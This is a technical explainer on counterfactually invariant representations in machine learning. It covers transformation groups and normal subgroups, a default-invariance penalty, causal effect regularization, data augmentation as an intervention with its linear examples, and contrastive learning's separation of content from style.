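- Y := h(X_hid, U_D, U_Y), the label

The sign ∘ means the transformation on its right comes first. The hidden variable U_D selects a sequence of transformations from G_D, and U_I selects one from G_I. T combines the two sequences by alternating between their members. For example, if the task is to name a digit and its colour, permuting the colour channels belongs to G_D and rotating the image belongs to G_I. In the terms used earlier, Zc consists of X_hid and U_D, and Zs is U_I.

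Mouli and Ribeiro assume that U_D and U_I are independent, so their model contains no spurious correlation. They are concerned instead that the training data may contain only one value of U_I, as when every photograph is upright. Their first two theorems compare individual images and do not require independence, so they also apply when the irrelevant transformation is correlated with the label.

A representation is counterfactually invariant in this model if, for every image, it stays the same whatever value U_I takes, with X_hid and U_D held fixed. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) also defines a weaker version, which only requires the distribution of the output to stay the same, given the actual value of Zs and a chosen set of other variables. The earlier representation that records whether stroke and colour match satisfies only the weaker version, with the set of other variables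 empty.

### Theorem 1 and the rod

Counterfactual invariance implies invariance under G_I, but the converse is false (Theorem 1).

The first half is easy to prove. Applying one more irrelevant transformation to an observed image produces an image that the model could have generated with a different U_I and the same X_hid and U_D. A counterfactually invariant representation must therefore give both images the same value.

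For the second half, Mouli and Ribeiro use images of a rod. The label says whether the rod is upright or flat, so quarter turns belong to G_D. Sideways shifts, where pixels that leave on one side come back on the other, belong to G_I because they don't change the orientation. The representation is the sum of the pixels in the middle row.

Suppose the rod is 11 pixels long and one pixel wide, and each of its pixels has the value 1. In training, the rod is always at the centre before any rotation.

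- An upright rod crosses the middle row once, so the sum is 1.
- A flat rod lies along the middle row, so the sum is 11.
- Shifting either image sideways doesn't change the sum, because every pixel stays in its row.

The representation is therefore invariant under G_I and separates the two labels perfectly. But if the upright rod is shifted five pixels to the right and the image is then turned a quarter turn anticlockwise, the rod lies flat five rows above the centre, and the sum is 0. A classifier that takes small sums to mean "upright" mislabels it. The error comes from the irrelevant shift, which the turn made vertical, and the representation is not invariant to vertical shifts.

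Premise 3 fails here. Sideways shifts don't change the rod's orientation, as premise 1 requires. But Zs includes the shift made before the turn, and once the rod is flat, no sideways shift can change its height in the image.

### Theorem 2 and normal subgroups

Theorem 2 shows that the two kinds of invariance coincide if G_I is a normal subgroup of the group that G_D and G_I generate together. A subgroup H of a group G is normal if ghg⁻¹ is in H for every h in H and every g in G. That is, undoing g, applying h and then redoing g must have the same effect as some member of H.

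Sideways shifts fail this test because turning the image back by 90 degrees, shifting it sideways and turning it forward again produces a vertical shift, which is not in G_I. Colour swaps pass the test when the other transformations are rotations, because recolouring and rotating give the same image in either order.

The proof uses normality to change the order of the transformations. If t is irrelevant and d is relevant, then dtd⁻¹ is some irrelevant transformation t′, so d∘t = t′∘d. An irrelevant transformation made before d has the same effect as another irrelevant one made after it. For an image with one relevant transformation and an irrelevant one on either side of it, we get

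φ(t₁∘d∘t₂∘X_hid) = φ(d∘t₂∘X_hid) = φ(t₂′∘d∘X_hid) = φ(d∘X_hid).

The first and last steps use invariance under G_I, and the middle one uses normality. The result doesn't contain t₁ or t₂, so φ would be the same for any other choice of irrelevant transformations. The same argument works for longer sequences.

For the rod, the solution is to enlarge G_I to include all shifts, vertical as well as sideways. Turning the rod back, shifting it in any direction and turning it forward again has the same effect as a single shift, so the larger group is normal. The largest row sum is one representation invariant under this group. It is 1 for an upright rod and 11 for a flat one, wherever the rod lies.

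Enlarging the group can also remove information that the task needs. Suppose a task depends on an image's orientation but not on whether the image is reflected top to bottom. Rotating the image a quarter turn, reflecting it top to bottom and rotating it back gives a left-to-right reflection. The two reflections together make a half turn, so any normal subgroup that contains the first reflection also contains the half turn. No counterfactually invariant representation can then distinguish an upright image from an upside-down one, even though the task depends on orientation.

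Mouli and Ribeiro tested the problem on 60 by 60 pixel images, where the task was to predict how far an image had been rotated. The training images were rotated but not shifted. The test images were shifted sideways by 20 pixels and then rotated. A model strictly invariant to sideways shifts was right on 100% of the training images and 75% of the test images. The description of this test in their Appendix A calls the rotations G_I and the shifts G_D, but these names should be swapped because the model has to predict the rotation.

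The 75% accuracy fits the explanation. Suppose the images are rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, each equally often. After a rotation of 0 or 180 degrees, the shift is still sideways, so the model must predict as well as it did in training. All the errors then fall on the images rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, and the model must get half of those wrong. But this is one result for one model on a task built to show the effect, so we can't infer from it how often the problem occurs in practice.

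For the rest of the paper, Mouli and Ribeiro assume that G_I is normal, and their training method searches for it among a list of candidate groups. Their later paper, *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-invariant Classification in OOD Tasks*, starts instead from known equivalence relations, which specify when two inputs count as the same in some respect, and derives the transformations from them.

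### Random transformations as a test of independence

In Mouli and Ribeiro's model, the transformations are independent of the canonical image they act on. In *Group invariance principles for causal generative models*, Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues (2017) use transformation groups to test a similar assumption, that a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns it into an effect. They do not require any predictor to be invariant.

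The introductory example is a picture of a red triangle that seems to cover part of a yellow square. The yellow shape could instead be an irregular polygon in front of the red one, with edges that happen to line up. To compare these explanations, we count the straight lines on which the edges lie. There are seven, three for the triangle and four for the square. Then we imagine rotating the yellow object by a random angle. If it lies behind the triangle, there are usually still seven lines. If it lies in front, the rotation breaks the alignment and there are usually at least nine. The second explanation can account for the original seven only by coincidence, so the first is more likely.

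The general test compares the observed value of some quantity C with its average after a random transformation g of the cause. For a cause x and a mechanism m, the two look independent if

C(m x) ≈ average over g of C(m g x).

For example, suppose a cause has two coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and the mechanism doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged. Let C be the average variance of the two output coordinates. If the mechanism doubles the coordinate that varies more, C is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. If it doubles the other, C is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The average of C over all rotations of the cause is 6.25. A value far from this average suggests that the mechanism is tuned to the cause. With two coordinates the evidence is weak, because random rotations give values anywhere from 4 to 8.5. The test relies on these values clustering around their average, as they can when there are many coordinates.

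The group has a different role here than in the argument for invariance. Rotating the cause may completely change the effect and a label that depends on it. Besserve and colleagues only test whether the observed C is typical of the values that random rotations produce. Passing this test therefore gives no reason to make a classifier invariant to those rotations.

They also tested the method on simulated data with five clusters of points in 20 dimensions. The ratio of the observed C to its average was close to 1 when a clustering algorithm recovered the clusters correctly, and varied more widely, from roughly 0.98 to 1.1, when it failed. They had drawn the positions and shapes of the clusters independently, so the assumption behind the test was true by construction.

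## Deciding which transformations should not matter

The argument for invariance assumes that someone has already chosen a group of transformations. Often there is only a list of candidate transformations, such as permutations of the colour channels, quarter turns and flips, and the label may depend on some of them. One way to decide is to rely on what people know about the task. Another is to impose every invariance on the list unless the training data contradict it. A third is to estimate how much each attribute affects the label.

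### Prior knowledge

*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) gives the standard example, in which we know before seeing any data that rotating a picture does not change whether it shows a cat or a dog. That knowledge is enough to choose rotations as the group, even if every training picture is upright.

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) points out that reliable prediction on inputs outside the range of the training data is infeasible without additional assumptions. It assumes that whatever moves an input outside that range has no influence on the label. Even then, prediction fails if the change is so drastic that, for example, a cow is no longer recognisable.

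Prior knowledge works well for colours and angles. It helps less with a factor like habitat, whose relevance depends on how people label the pictures and where they will use the classifier. It can also be wrong in detail, as when someone used to animal photographs assumes that digits may be rotated too.

### Invariance by default

Mouli and Ribeiro propose a rule for cases where nobody knows which candidate transformations are irrelevant. Suppose a learner has seen the sequence (A, B) many times, always with the label C, but has never seen (B, A). Ordinary statistical learning leaves the label of (B, A) undefined. Under their rule, the learner assumes that order does not matter unless the training data show that it does. They compare this to a finding about young children. A child who learns that choosing F after seeing D earns a treat will assume that choosing D after seeing F earns one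 too, while monkeys and baboons do not.

Mouli and Ribeiro justify this by arguing that people collect data "economically", meaning that they vary the things that matter to the task. A collection of dog photographs contains many breeds but few upside-down dogs. They therefore count the lack of variation in orientation as evidence that orientation does not affect the label. This is reasonable for photographs of animals, but data can lack variation for other reasons. A hospital's X-rays may all show adults because the hospital doesn't treat children, even though age may well matter for reading them.

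### The Reynolds operator

To apply the rule, Mouli and Ribeiro need a network that can be invariant to any combination of the candidate groups. They build it from the weights of single neurons, starting with each group separately.

If we write an image as a vector x, each transformation in their groups is a matrix T that multiplies x. The Reynolds operator is the average of all the matrices in the group:

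T̄ = (1/|G|) Σ T,

where |G| is the number of transformations. Applying some member T of the group before T̄ only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so T̄T = T̄. It follows that T̄ is a projection, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and its eigenvalues are all 0 or 1.

A neuron computes wᵀx + b from its weights w and a constant b, and then applies a non-linear function. The sum wᵀx + b is invariant under the group exactly when wᵀT̄ = wᵀ, so that averaging leaves the weights unchanged. In one direction, if wᵀT̄ = wᵀ, then

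wᵀTx = wᵀT̄Tx = wᵀT̄x = wᵀx.

In the other direction, if wᵀT = wᵀ for every T, then taking the average over all T gives wᵀT̄ = wᵀ.

The smallest example is a single pixel with a red value r and a green value g. The group consists of the identity and the colour swap, whose matrices are

[1 0; 0 1] and [0 1; 1 0],

with a semicolon between the rows. Their average is

T̄ = [½ ½; ½ ½].

The weights (1, 1) give r + g, which is invariant because multiplying the weights by T̄ returns (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) give r − g, which is not invariant because swapping the colours reverses its sign. Multiplying these weights by T̄ returns (0, 0). Any pair of weights is a combination of these two pairs. For example, 3r + g = 2(r + g) + (r − g). The neuron is invariant to the swap only if the coefficient of r − g is zero.

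### Ordering the weights by invariance

When there are several candidate groups, Mouli and Ribeiro divide the space of weights into parts according to which groups each part is invariant to. Their worked example is a filter with 27 weights, for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels. The candidate groups are the rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and the permutations of the channels.

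A 3×3 filter over three channels that is invariant to quarter turns must have, in each channel, one weight for the centre pixel, one for the four edge pixels and one for the four corners. The weights can differ between channels, so the filter has nine free weights. A filter that is invariant to channel permutations can have a different weight for each of the nine pixels but must use the same weights in all three channels, so it also has nine. A filter that is invariant to both has only three.

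The method starts with these three dimensions. It then takes the nine dimensions of rotation-invariant weights and removes their overlap with the first three, which leaves six that are invariant to rotation but not to colour. In the same way, it finds six that are invariant to colour but not to rotation. The remaining 12 dimensions (27 − 3 − 6 − 6) are invariant to neither. A neuron built from these parts still has 27 weights and one constant, so it can compute everything an ordinary neuron can.

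Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ times a penalty. To calculate the penalty, we find the least invariant part that has non-zero weights, and call the number of groups it ignores its level. The penalty is the number of parts at higher levels, used or not, plus the number of parts in use at that level. For the patch, this gives:

| Parts of the weight space in use | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Only the part that ignores both groups | 1 |
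| One of the parts that ignore a single group, and none that ignores neither | 2 |
| Both parts that ignore a single group, and none that ignores neither | 3 |
| The part that ignores neither | 4 |

Since a count has no useful gradient, the network trains with a smooth approximation to it.

To choose λ, Mouli and Ribeiro set aside some of the training data and measure the accuracy on it for each value of λ they try. They then take the largest λ whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. The chosen network should therefore be as invariant as possible without a significant loss of accuracy.

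Dividing the weight space could take exponentially long in the number of groups, though it took less than a minute in all of Mouli and Ribeiro's experiments. The penalty also misses some invariances. If a neuron takes a sequence of five numbers and its second and fourth weights are equal, swapping the second and fourth numbers doesn't change its output. In one of their examples, making these two weights unequal removes this invariance but leaves the penalty at 3.

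### Results on twelve tasks

They tested the method on eight image tasks and four sequence tasks. For the images, they coloured MNIST digits red and used three candidate groups: quarter turns, permutations of the colour channels and a vertical flip. They ran each image task on all ten digits and also on threes and fours alone, which rotation cannot turn into each other.

In each task, the training images varied only in ways that affected the label. For example, when rotations and flips were irrelevant, the training images were upright and unflipped but coloured red, green or blue, and the network had to predict both the digit and its colour. The test images were also randomly rotated and flipped.

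The sequences contained ten whole numbers from 1 to 99. In the three tasks where some reordering was irrelevant, the training sequences were sorted and the test sequences were not. The target in these tasks was:

- the sum of all ten numbers, for which no reordering matters;
- the sum of all but the first, for which reordering the other nine doesn't matter;
- the sum of the numbers in even positions minus the sum of those in odd positions, for which reordering within either set doesn't matter.

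In the fourth task, the target was how many numbers came before the first one below 20, so their order always mattered. The order also varied in training.

The table gives accuracy on the test data. The standard network is a convolutional network for images and a transformer for sequences. The network with forced invariance ignores all the candidate transformations. For sequences, the table gives the accuracy of the best of three such models.

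| Data | Irrelevant transformations | Standard | Forced invariance | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 4 | none | 96.1% | 16.0% | 94.5% |
| Digits 3 and 4 | colour | 15.1% | 50.1% | 94.2% |
| Digits 3 and 4 | rotation, flip | 54.9% | 32.1% | 95.8% |
| Digits 3 and 4 | all three | 49.5% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| All digits | none | 89.4% | 15.6% | 90.9% |
| All digits | colour | 4.5% | 47.6% | 88.7% |
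| All digits | rotation, flip | 25.9% | 44.4% | 62.7% |
| All digits | all three | 11.3% | 68.5% | 65.0% |
| Sequences | none | 100.0% | 23.4% | 95.7% |
| Sequences | reordering within even or odd positions | 0.9% | 1.0% | 71.9% |
| Sequences | reordering all but the first | 12.2% | 10.7% | 42.1% |
| Sequences | any reordering | 20.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In six of the tasks, only some of the candidate transformations are relevant. The default rule does best in all six, by at least 18 points. In the other six, it either beats the better of the two alternatives or comes within five points of it.

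The other networks fail as expected. When rotation and flip are irrelevant, for example, the network with forced invariance also ignores colour, so it must guess among red, green and blue. It scores 32.1% on threes and fours, close to the 33% it would get by identifying the digit correctly and guessing the colour.

The penalty produces the gains on threes and fours. With λ set to zero, a network with the same structure scores only 15.7% when colour is irrelevant, about the same as the standard network.

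The results are weaker on all ten digits. A network that was exactly invariant to the irrelevant transformations would give each test image the same prediction as its untransformed version, so its accuracy would be the same on test images as on held-out images of the training kind, apart from chance. When all three groups were irrelevant, the network scored 97.8% on held-out images and 65.0% on test images, so it had not learned to ignore all three. On threes and fours, the scores were much closer, at 99.0% and 94.9%.

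Confusing 6 with 9 cannot explain most of this gap, because the invariant network of Wang, Zhu and colleagues still classified 96.15% of handwritten digits correctly.

The 5% rule also does not reliably select the λ that works best at test time, as Mouli and Ribeiro acknowledge. In the task of summing all but the first number, average accuracy was 80.4% without any penalty and 42.1% with the chosen λ. However, the runs without a penalty varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 74 points.

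The experimenters also built all twelve tasks to fit the method's assumptions. The list of candidates always included the irrelevant groups, these groups formed a normal subgroup, and the irrelevant transformations never varied in training. The tasks therefore do not test what happens when an irrelevant factor varies together with the label.

### The rule applied to the coloured digits

The coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues are such a case. Suppose the colour swap is one of the candidate transformations. Ignoring colour lowers the best possible training accuracy from 85% to 75%. This 10-point loss exceeds the 5% tolerance, so the rule would reject any λ large enough to make the network ignore colour, and the network would keep relying on it.

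The rule fails on the coloured digits because they violate an assumption of Mouli and Ribeiro's model, that irrelevant transformations are independent of everything that determines the label. Under this assumption, ignoring an irrelevant transformation does not reduce accuracy, provided that no orbit contains images with different labels, so any loss of accuracy is evidence that the transformation matters. In the coloured digits, the colour depends on the label, so ignoring it reduces accuracy even though it is irrelevant.

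The rule can remove the colour even when it is correlated with the label. If nobody flips any labels, the shape predicts the label perfectly, so the rule would remove the colour even if every high digit were red, because doing so would not reduce accuracy. With the flipped labels, the rule would still remove a colour that agreed with the label only 78% of the time, because the best possible accuracy would fall by just 3 points. The rule therefore protects against a shortcut that a network takes only because the colour is easier to learn than the shape, but not against one that substantially improves the best possible accuracy in training.

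The same tolerance can remove a relevant factor. Suppose the task is to name the colour of a digit, and every high digit in the training data is red and every low one green. The network can infer the colour from the shape, so ignoring colour does not worsen its fit to the training data, and the rule removes the factor it should keep. The rule works only if the relevant factors vary separately from the others, as they did in the twelve tasks.

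Changing the tolerance does not solve the problem. A tolerance above 10 points would remove the colour from these digits, but it would also remove relevant factors that improve accuracy by up to that amount. Lin and colleagues' two processes give the same pooled data, although the shape is relevant in one and the colour in the other, so any rule that uses only these data is wrong in one of the two cases, whatever its tolerance.

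### Asymmetry learning

In *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-invariant Classification in OOD Tasks*, Mouli and Ribeiro choose the invariances by searching over causal models. Each candidate model specifies which of the transformations derived from the user's equivalence relations affect the label. They look for the simplest model that connects the label to the transformations associated with label changes. The classifier's output must change under these transformations and stay the same under the others.

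Equivalence relations can describe properties that are hard to express as a rearrangement of pixels. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a swinging pendulum whose initial potential energy should not affect the prediction. Mouli and Ribeiro demonstrated the method on two physics tasks. They also showed theoretically that, under certain identifiability conditions, the search finds a classifier that performs as well after the transformations change as it does on the training distribution.

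These conditions cannot hold for both of Lin and colleagues' processes if the search receives only the pooled images and labels, because it would have to select the same causal model for both. If the search connects a transformation to the label whenever the two are associated, it will keep the colour in the coloured digits, just as the earlier rule does. Choosing the simplest model helps when an irrelevant factor does not improve prediction, but here the colour does improve it. The search therefore has the same limit unless it receives further information, such as which environment each image came from or how the colour arose.

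Recent work on finding symmetries in data includes *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* and *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025). The second paper concerns diagnosing symmetries that a data distribution breaks. However, a broken symmetry does not show that the label depends on the transformation. The coloured training images are not symmetric under the colour swap, and upright photographs of cats are not symmetric under rotation, yet colour and angle are irrelevant to these tasks.

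### Estimating each attribute's effect

*Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) presents AutoACER, a method that first estimates how much changing an attribute would change the label. It then trains the classifier so that the classifier's sensitivity to the attribute matches this estimate, instead of always forcing that sensitivity to zero.

This is useful when an attribute has a small but real effect. Suppose the annotators who use colour to label the blurred tenth of the digits call red ones high and green ones low. Changing the colour from green to red would raise the probability of the label "high" by 0.1. Strict invariance would remove this effect, while AutoACER would train a classifier to change its predictions by about the same amount.

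For the theoretical analysis, the paper assumes that the representation has separate features for each attribute. The penalty on an attribute's weights then has the strength

λ = 1 / |estimated causal effect|.

An attribute with an estimated effect of 0.5 gets a strength of 2, and one with an estimated effect of 0.05 gets a strength of 20. The paper proves that training then finds a classifier that uses only the causal attributes, provided the estimates rank the attributes correctly up to some constant factor. The estimates can therefore be inaccurate, as long as those for irrelevant attributes are far enough below those for relevant ones.

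For the coloured digits, the true effect of shape on the label is 0.5, and repainting a digit has no effect. With estimates close to these values, AutoACER would penalise colour much more heavily than shape and so remove the shortcut that the default rule keeps.

The difficulty is in obtaining such estimates. A common approach is to compare examples that differ in one attribute and agree in the others. In the pooled training images, this gives:

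| | Probability of "high" if red | Probability of "high" if green |
|---|---|---|
| High digit | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Low digit | 0.65 | 0.06 |

For a given shape, the probability of the label "high" is 0.60 higher for red digits than for green ones. For a given colour, it is only 0.29 higher for high digits than for low ones. The comparison therefore ranks colour above shape. The penalty strengths would be about 1.7 for colour and 3.4 for shape, so the method would suppress shape, the relevant attribute, more than colour, the shortcut.

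Better estimates require knowing how the data arose. If the correlation comes from a common cause that someone recorded, we can compare examples that share it. In the two-clerk example, colour and digit are independent within each clerk's work, so comparing digits by the same clerk gives an effect of zero for colour. In the original coloured digits, the label determines the colour, so no such comparison removes the link. An experiment would remove it. For example, we could repaint some of the digits before annotators see them and check whether the labels change.

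The same experiment would distinguish Lin and colleagues' two processes. Repainting a digit would not affect its label in the process where shape is relevant, but in the one where colour is relevant, repainting it from green to red would raise the probability of "high" from 0.15 to 0.85.

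## Data augmentation as an intervention on the irrelevant part

If we know that colour doesn't affect the labels, we can repaint the digits in the finished data set and keep the old labels. This is data augmentation. Under the conditions set out below, it produces the same data as repainting the digits before annotators see them.

### Training on transformed copies

At each training step, augmentation draws a random transformation g and computes the loss on the transformed image with the original label, ℓ(f(g·x), y). *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) describes this as averaging over the group action. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that augmentation changes the data distribution rather than the model.

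Suppose we swap red and green in each coloured digit with probability q. The colour agreed with the label in 85% of the training images, and it now agrees in a share

0.85(1 − q) + 0.15q.

When q is 0.1, colour predicts the label with 78% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape, so the best rule still follows colour. When q is 0.2, colour's accuracy falls to 71% and the best rule follows shape, although its confidence still varies with colour. When q is 0.5, colour carries no information about the label and the best predictor ignores it. Augmentation works even if the original data contain no images with mismatched colours, whereas weighting the examples does not.

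*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) compares augmentation with two ways of making a network exactly invariant. One is to average the network's output or features over the group, which works with any network but requires one evaluation for each member of the group. For an infinite group, we can only average over a random sample. The other is to build the network from equivariant layers followed by an invariant one, which requires a design specific to the group. *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (2020) proves that a perfectly equivariant network learns the same thing from an example and its transformed copy, so augmentation adds nothing.

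Augmentation gives only approximate invariance. According to *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024), we can expect it only towards the end of training and on inputs like the training data. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on rotated images were still far from robust to rotation. The paper proposes rotating every image to a standard orientation before it enters the network, which guarantees invariance.

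The approximate invariance may also be confined to part of the network. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) compared ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks, which both learned to classify randomly rotated digits with over 98% accuracy. The ordinary networks seemed to become invariant only in their final layers. *SEIS* (2026) measured invariance inside a network that outlines objects in images. Augmentation raised the invariance score at the network's narrowest layer, but only from about 0.09 to 0.18.

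The group argument applies to every predictor built on φ only if φ itself is invariant. If the earlier layers still encode colour and someone trains a new final layer on unaugmented images, the shortcut can return.

Training with augmentation can work better than exact invariance. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) compared networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Networks that were exactly invariant to horizontal flips beat networks with neither invariance nor augmentation, but networks trained with augmentation did better still when the training set was small or medium-sized. Invariance therefore doesn't explain the entire benefit of augmentation.

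### When repainting is as good as an experiment

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, start from these equations:

- X := τ(Y, C, N_X)
- Y := f(X) + ε(C) + N_Y

Here C is a hidden common cause, not the colour. The function f takes the whole input but may ignore parts of it. The rest of the label, ε(C) + N_Y, is the residual. C affects both the input and the residual, so the two are correlated. As a result, ordinary regression attributes some of C's effect to the input, an error called confounding bias.

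Suppose the augmentation does not change f, so that f(g·x) = f(x). If we had transformed the input before the label arose, the label would have been

f(g·X) + ε(C) + N_Y = f(X) + ε(C) + N_Y = Y.

Transforming the input afterwards and keeping the label therefore gives the same pair (g·X, Y). Akbar and colleagues call this a soft intervention, because it modifies the equation for X instead of setting X to a chosen value. The result holds only if f ignores the transformation, which we cannot establish from the data.

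The model also allows the label to affect the input, so it covers the coloured digits. The image determines the label, apart from random flips, and the label determines the image's colour. This loop has a stable solution because f ignores the colour.

### Two linear examples

We can calculate the effect of augmentation exactly in a small linear model. Let X1, C and N be independent, each with mean zero and variance 1, and let

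Y := X1 + C and X2 := C + N.

The true function is f(X) = X1, and X2 is irrelevant. Plain regression gives X1 a weight of 1 and X2 a weight of Cov(X2, Y)/Var(X2) = 1/2. Using X2 lowers the mean squared error in training from 1, the error of f, to 0.5. But if the correlation reversed, with X2 := −C + N, the regression's error would be 2.5, while that of f would still be 1.

Adding noise to X2 doesn't change f, so it is a valid augmentation. If the noise has variance s, the covariance with Y stays at 1 and the variance of X2 rises to 2 + s. The weight on X2 is then

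1/(2 + s).

It is 1/4 for s = 2 and 1/100 for s = 98. Adding noise to X2 shrinks the shortcut but removes it only in the limit of unbounded noise. The colour swap with q = 0.5 removes its shortcut completely because the new colour is independent of the old one, whereas X2 plus noise still depends on X2.

Akbar and colleagues measure confounding bias by the excess risk under intervention, which is the average squared difference between the predictions and f(X) when X is set independently of C but keeps its usual distribution. In this example it is 2/(2 + s)², which falls from 0.5 without noise (s = 0) to 0.125 at s = 2.

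Now suppose that C also affects the relevant variable:

X1 := C + N1, X2 := C + N2 and Y := X1 + C.

| | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain regression | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Unbounded noise on X2 | 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Removing X2 moves the weight on X1 further from its true value, because X1 is now the only source of information about C. The predictions still improve by this measure. Augmentation cannot remove the remaining bias, because any change to X1 would also change f.

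In linear Gaussian models with unlimited data, Akbar and colleagues prove that a valid augmentation never increases the excess risk. The weights themselves can still become less accurate. In the example above, the sum of their squared errors rises from 2/9 to 1/4. The paper's linear experiments measure error in the weights, so the theorem does not guarantee the improvements they show.

The theorem also states that augmentation helps exactly when it perturbs features correlated with the residual. This condition doesn't seem quite right. Suppose that X1 := C + N, X2 := N and Y := X1 + C. X2 is independent of C, so under this condition adding noise to X2 should make no difference. But plain regression can recover C as X1 − X2, so it predicts 2X1 − X2, with an excess risk of 1. Adding unbounded noise to X2 changes the prediction to 1.5·X1 and reduces the excess risk to 1/2. The algebra in the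 proof instead supports the condition that augmentation helps when it perturbs a direction in which plain regression has the wrong weight.

### IV-like regression

An instrumental variable is a source of variation in the input that is independent of the residual and affects the outcome only through the input. For example, a lottery for places on a training course can be an instrument for the course's effect on earnings. Winners and losers differ systematically only in how many of them take the course, so any difference in their average earnings must come from the course.

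The parameter G of an augmentation, such as the angle of a rotation or the added noise, is also random and changes the input. But it never changes the label, because f ignores it. The average label is therefore the same for every G, and many functions fit this fact equally well, including one that ignores the input. Akbar and colleagues call such a variable "IV-like" and add the ordinary loss to choose among these functions. For squared error, their method minimises

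E[(Y − E[h(GX) | G])²] + α · E[(Y − h(GX))²]

over predictors h, where GX is the transformed input. The first term penalises a predictor whose average output changes with G, and the second rewards accuracy.

In the first linear example, the first term equals a constant plus s times the squared weight on X2. Minimising the sum is then the same as ordinary augmentation with noise of variance

s(1 + 1/α).

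With s = 1 and α = 0.1, this factor is 11, and the weight on X2 falls from 1/3 to 1/13. For linear Gaussian models in general, IV-like regression minimises the worst loss over all augmentations up to a strength set by this factor. Its excess risk is never higher than that of ordinary augmentation. In a linear model, though, adding more noise would do the same. IV-like regression is more useful where a stronger transformation is impractical, but its equivalence to stronger augmentation is not guaranteed there.

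### Simulations and real data

Akbar and colleagues simulated linear data with 32 input variables and 2,048 examples, and added noise in all 31 directions that leave f unchanged. Augmentation estimated f more accurately than plain regression, and IV-like regression was more accurate still when the noise was neither very weak nor very strong. Using G as an ordinary instrument, without the second term, generally did badly. The setup is favorable, because the 31 directions determine f up to a single scale factor. The results were similar when each direction received noise only with probability 2/3.

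The test on real data used 12 data sets from an optical device. A laptop screen shows a 3 by 3 pixel image, a webcam records it, and a photodiode measures the light. A hidden variable controls two lamps, one shining on the webcam and the other on the photodiode. Errors range from 0, for the true function, to 1. The table gives the average errors for three kinds of augmentation and for all of them together. In this test, the IV-like method sets α by estimating the length of the true weight vector from the data.

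| Method | Rotations and flips | Pixel permutations | Gaussian noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Augmentation | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| IV-like regression | 0.623 | 0.527 | 0.639 | 0.509 |
| Ordinary instrument | 0.689 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.640 |

Augmentation clearly helps, since the standard errors in the augmentation and plain regression rows are below 0.1. The evidence for IV-like regression is much weaker. IV-like regression does better than ordinary augmentation in two columns and worse in the other two, and all four differences are within one standard error. The paper's claim that it dominates ordinary augmentation is therefore too strong.

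The scale is defined so that a predictor that ignores the image scores 0.5 on every data set, and no method in the table has an average below that. Augmentation removed much of the harm that confounding did to the regression, but on average it did not recover a useful estimate of f.

Akbar and colleagues also tested the method on coloured digits with small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. These changes do not swap the two colours, but they still produced substantial gains over empirical risk minimisation. IV-like regression, with α chosen by cross-validation, performed best overall. They recommend using every available augmentation that leaves f unchanged, in the hope that some affect the spurious features.

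### Learning the unchanged factors without labels

Augmentation can also train a representation when there are no labels. Contrastive learning makes two randomly transformed views of each image. It trains φ to give similar representations to views of the same image and dissimilar ones to views of different images. SimCLR, a well-known method of this kind, uses a loss called InfoNCE. For image i, it is

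−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/t) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/t) ],

where z and z′ are the representations of the two views, sim is a measure of similarity, and t is a constant. The sum runs over all images in the batch. Without the comparison to other images, a constant representation would be a perfect solution.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what such a representation contains. They call the factors that augmentation leaves unchanged the content and the others the style. These are Zc and Zs only if the augmentation changes exactly the non-task-relevant factors. In causal terms, they treat the second view as a counterfactual, in which the content and the noise stay the same but the equation for the style changes.

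Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The augmentation never changes the content.
- Each style factor changes with positive probability, possibly together with others, and the new values can lie anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old ones.
- The map from factors to images is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The factors are continuous, and their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere.
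- The representation has as many dimensions as the content, and its values lie between 0 and 1.

The theorem allows for spurious correlations, since content may be correlated with style and may cause it. But a positive density means that every combination of content and style can occur, which rules out perfect correlation.

With many images in the batch, the contrastive loss approximates

E‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖² − H(φ(x)),

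where x̃ is the transformed image and H is the entropy, which is largest when the representations are spread evenly over the available space. The theorem says that any smooth φ that minimises this expression is an invertible function of the content. It contains all the information about the content and none about the style beyond what the content itself reveals.

The proof has three steps.

1. It constructs a function of the content alone whose values are spread evenly over the space. This function gives both views the same representation and has the largest possible entropy, so it reaches the minimum. Every other minimiser must therefore do both as well.
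2. Suppose a minimiser depended on some style factor. It would then vary with that factor throughout some region, and the augmentation would change the factor there with positive probability. Some pairs of views would have different representations, which contradicts the first step.
3. The minimiser is therefore a smooth function of the content alone, with evenly spread values and the same number of dimensions. An earlier result shows that such a function must be invertible.

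In a simulation with five content factors and five style factors, the representation explained at least 98% of the variance in content in every setting. When style depended on content, it also explained 80% of the variance in style. This is compatible with the theorem, because content then helps predict style. But the representation also explained 37% of the variance in style in a setting where content and style were independent, so it had apparently encoded some style as well.

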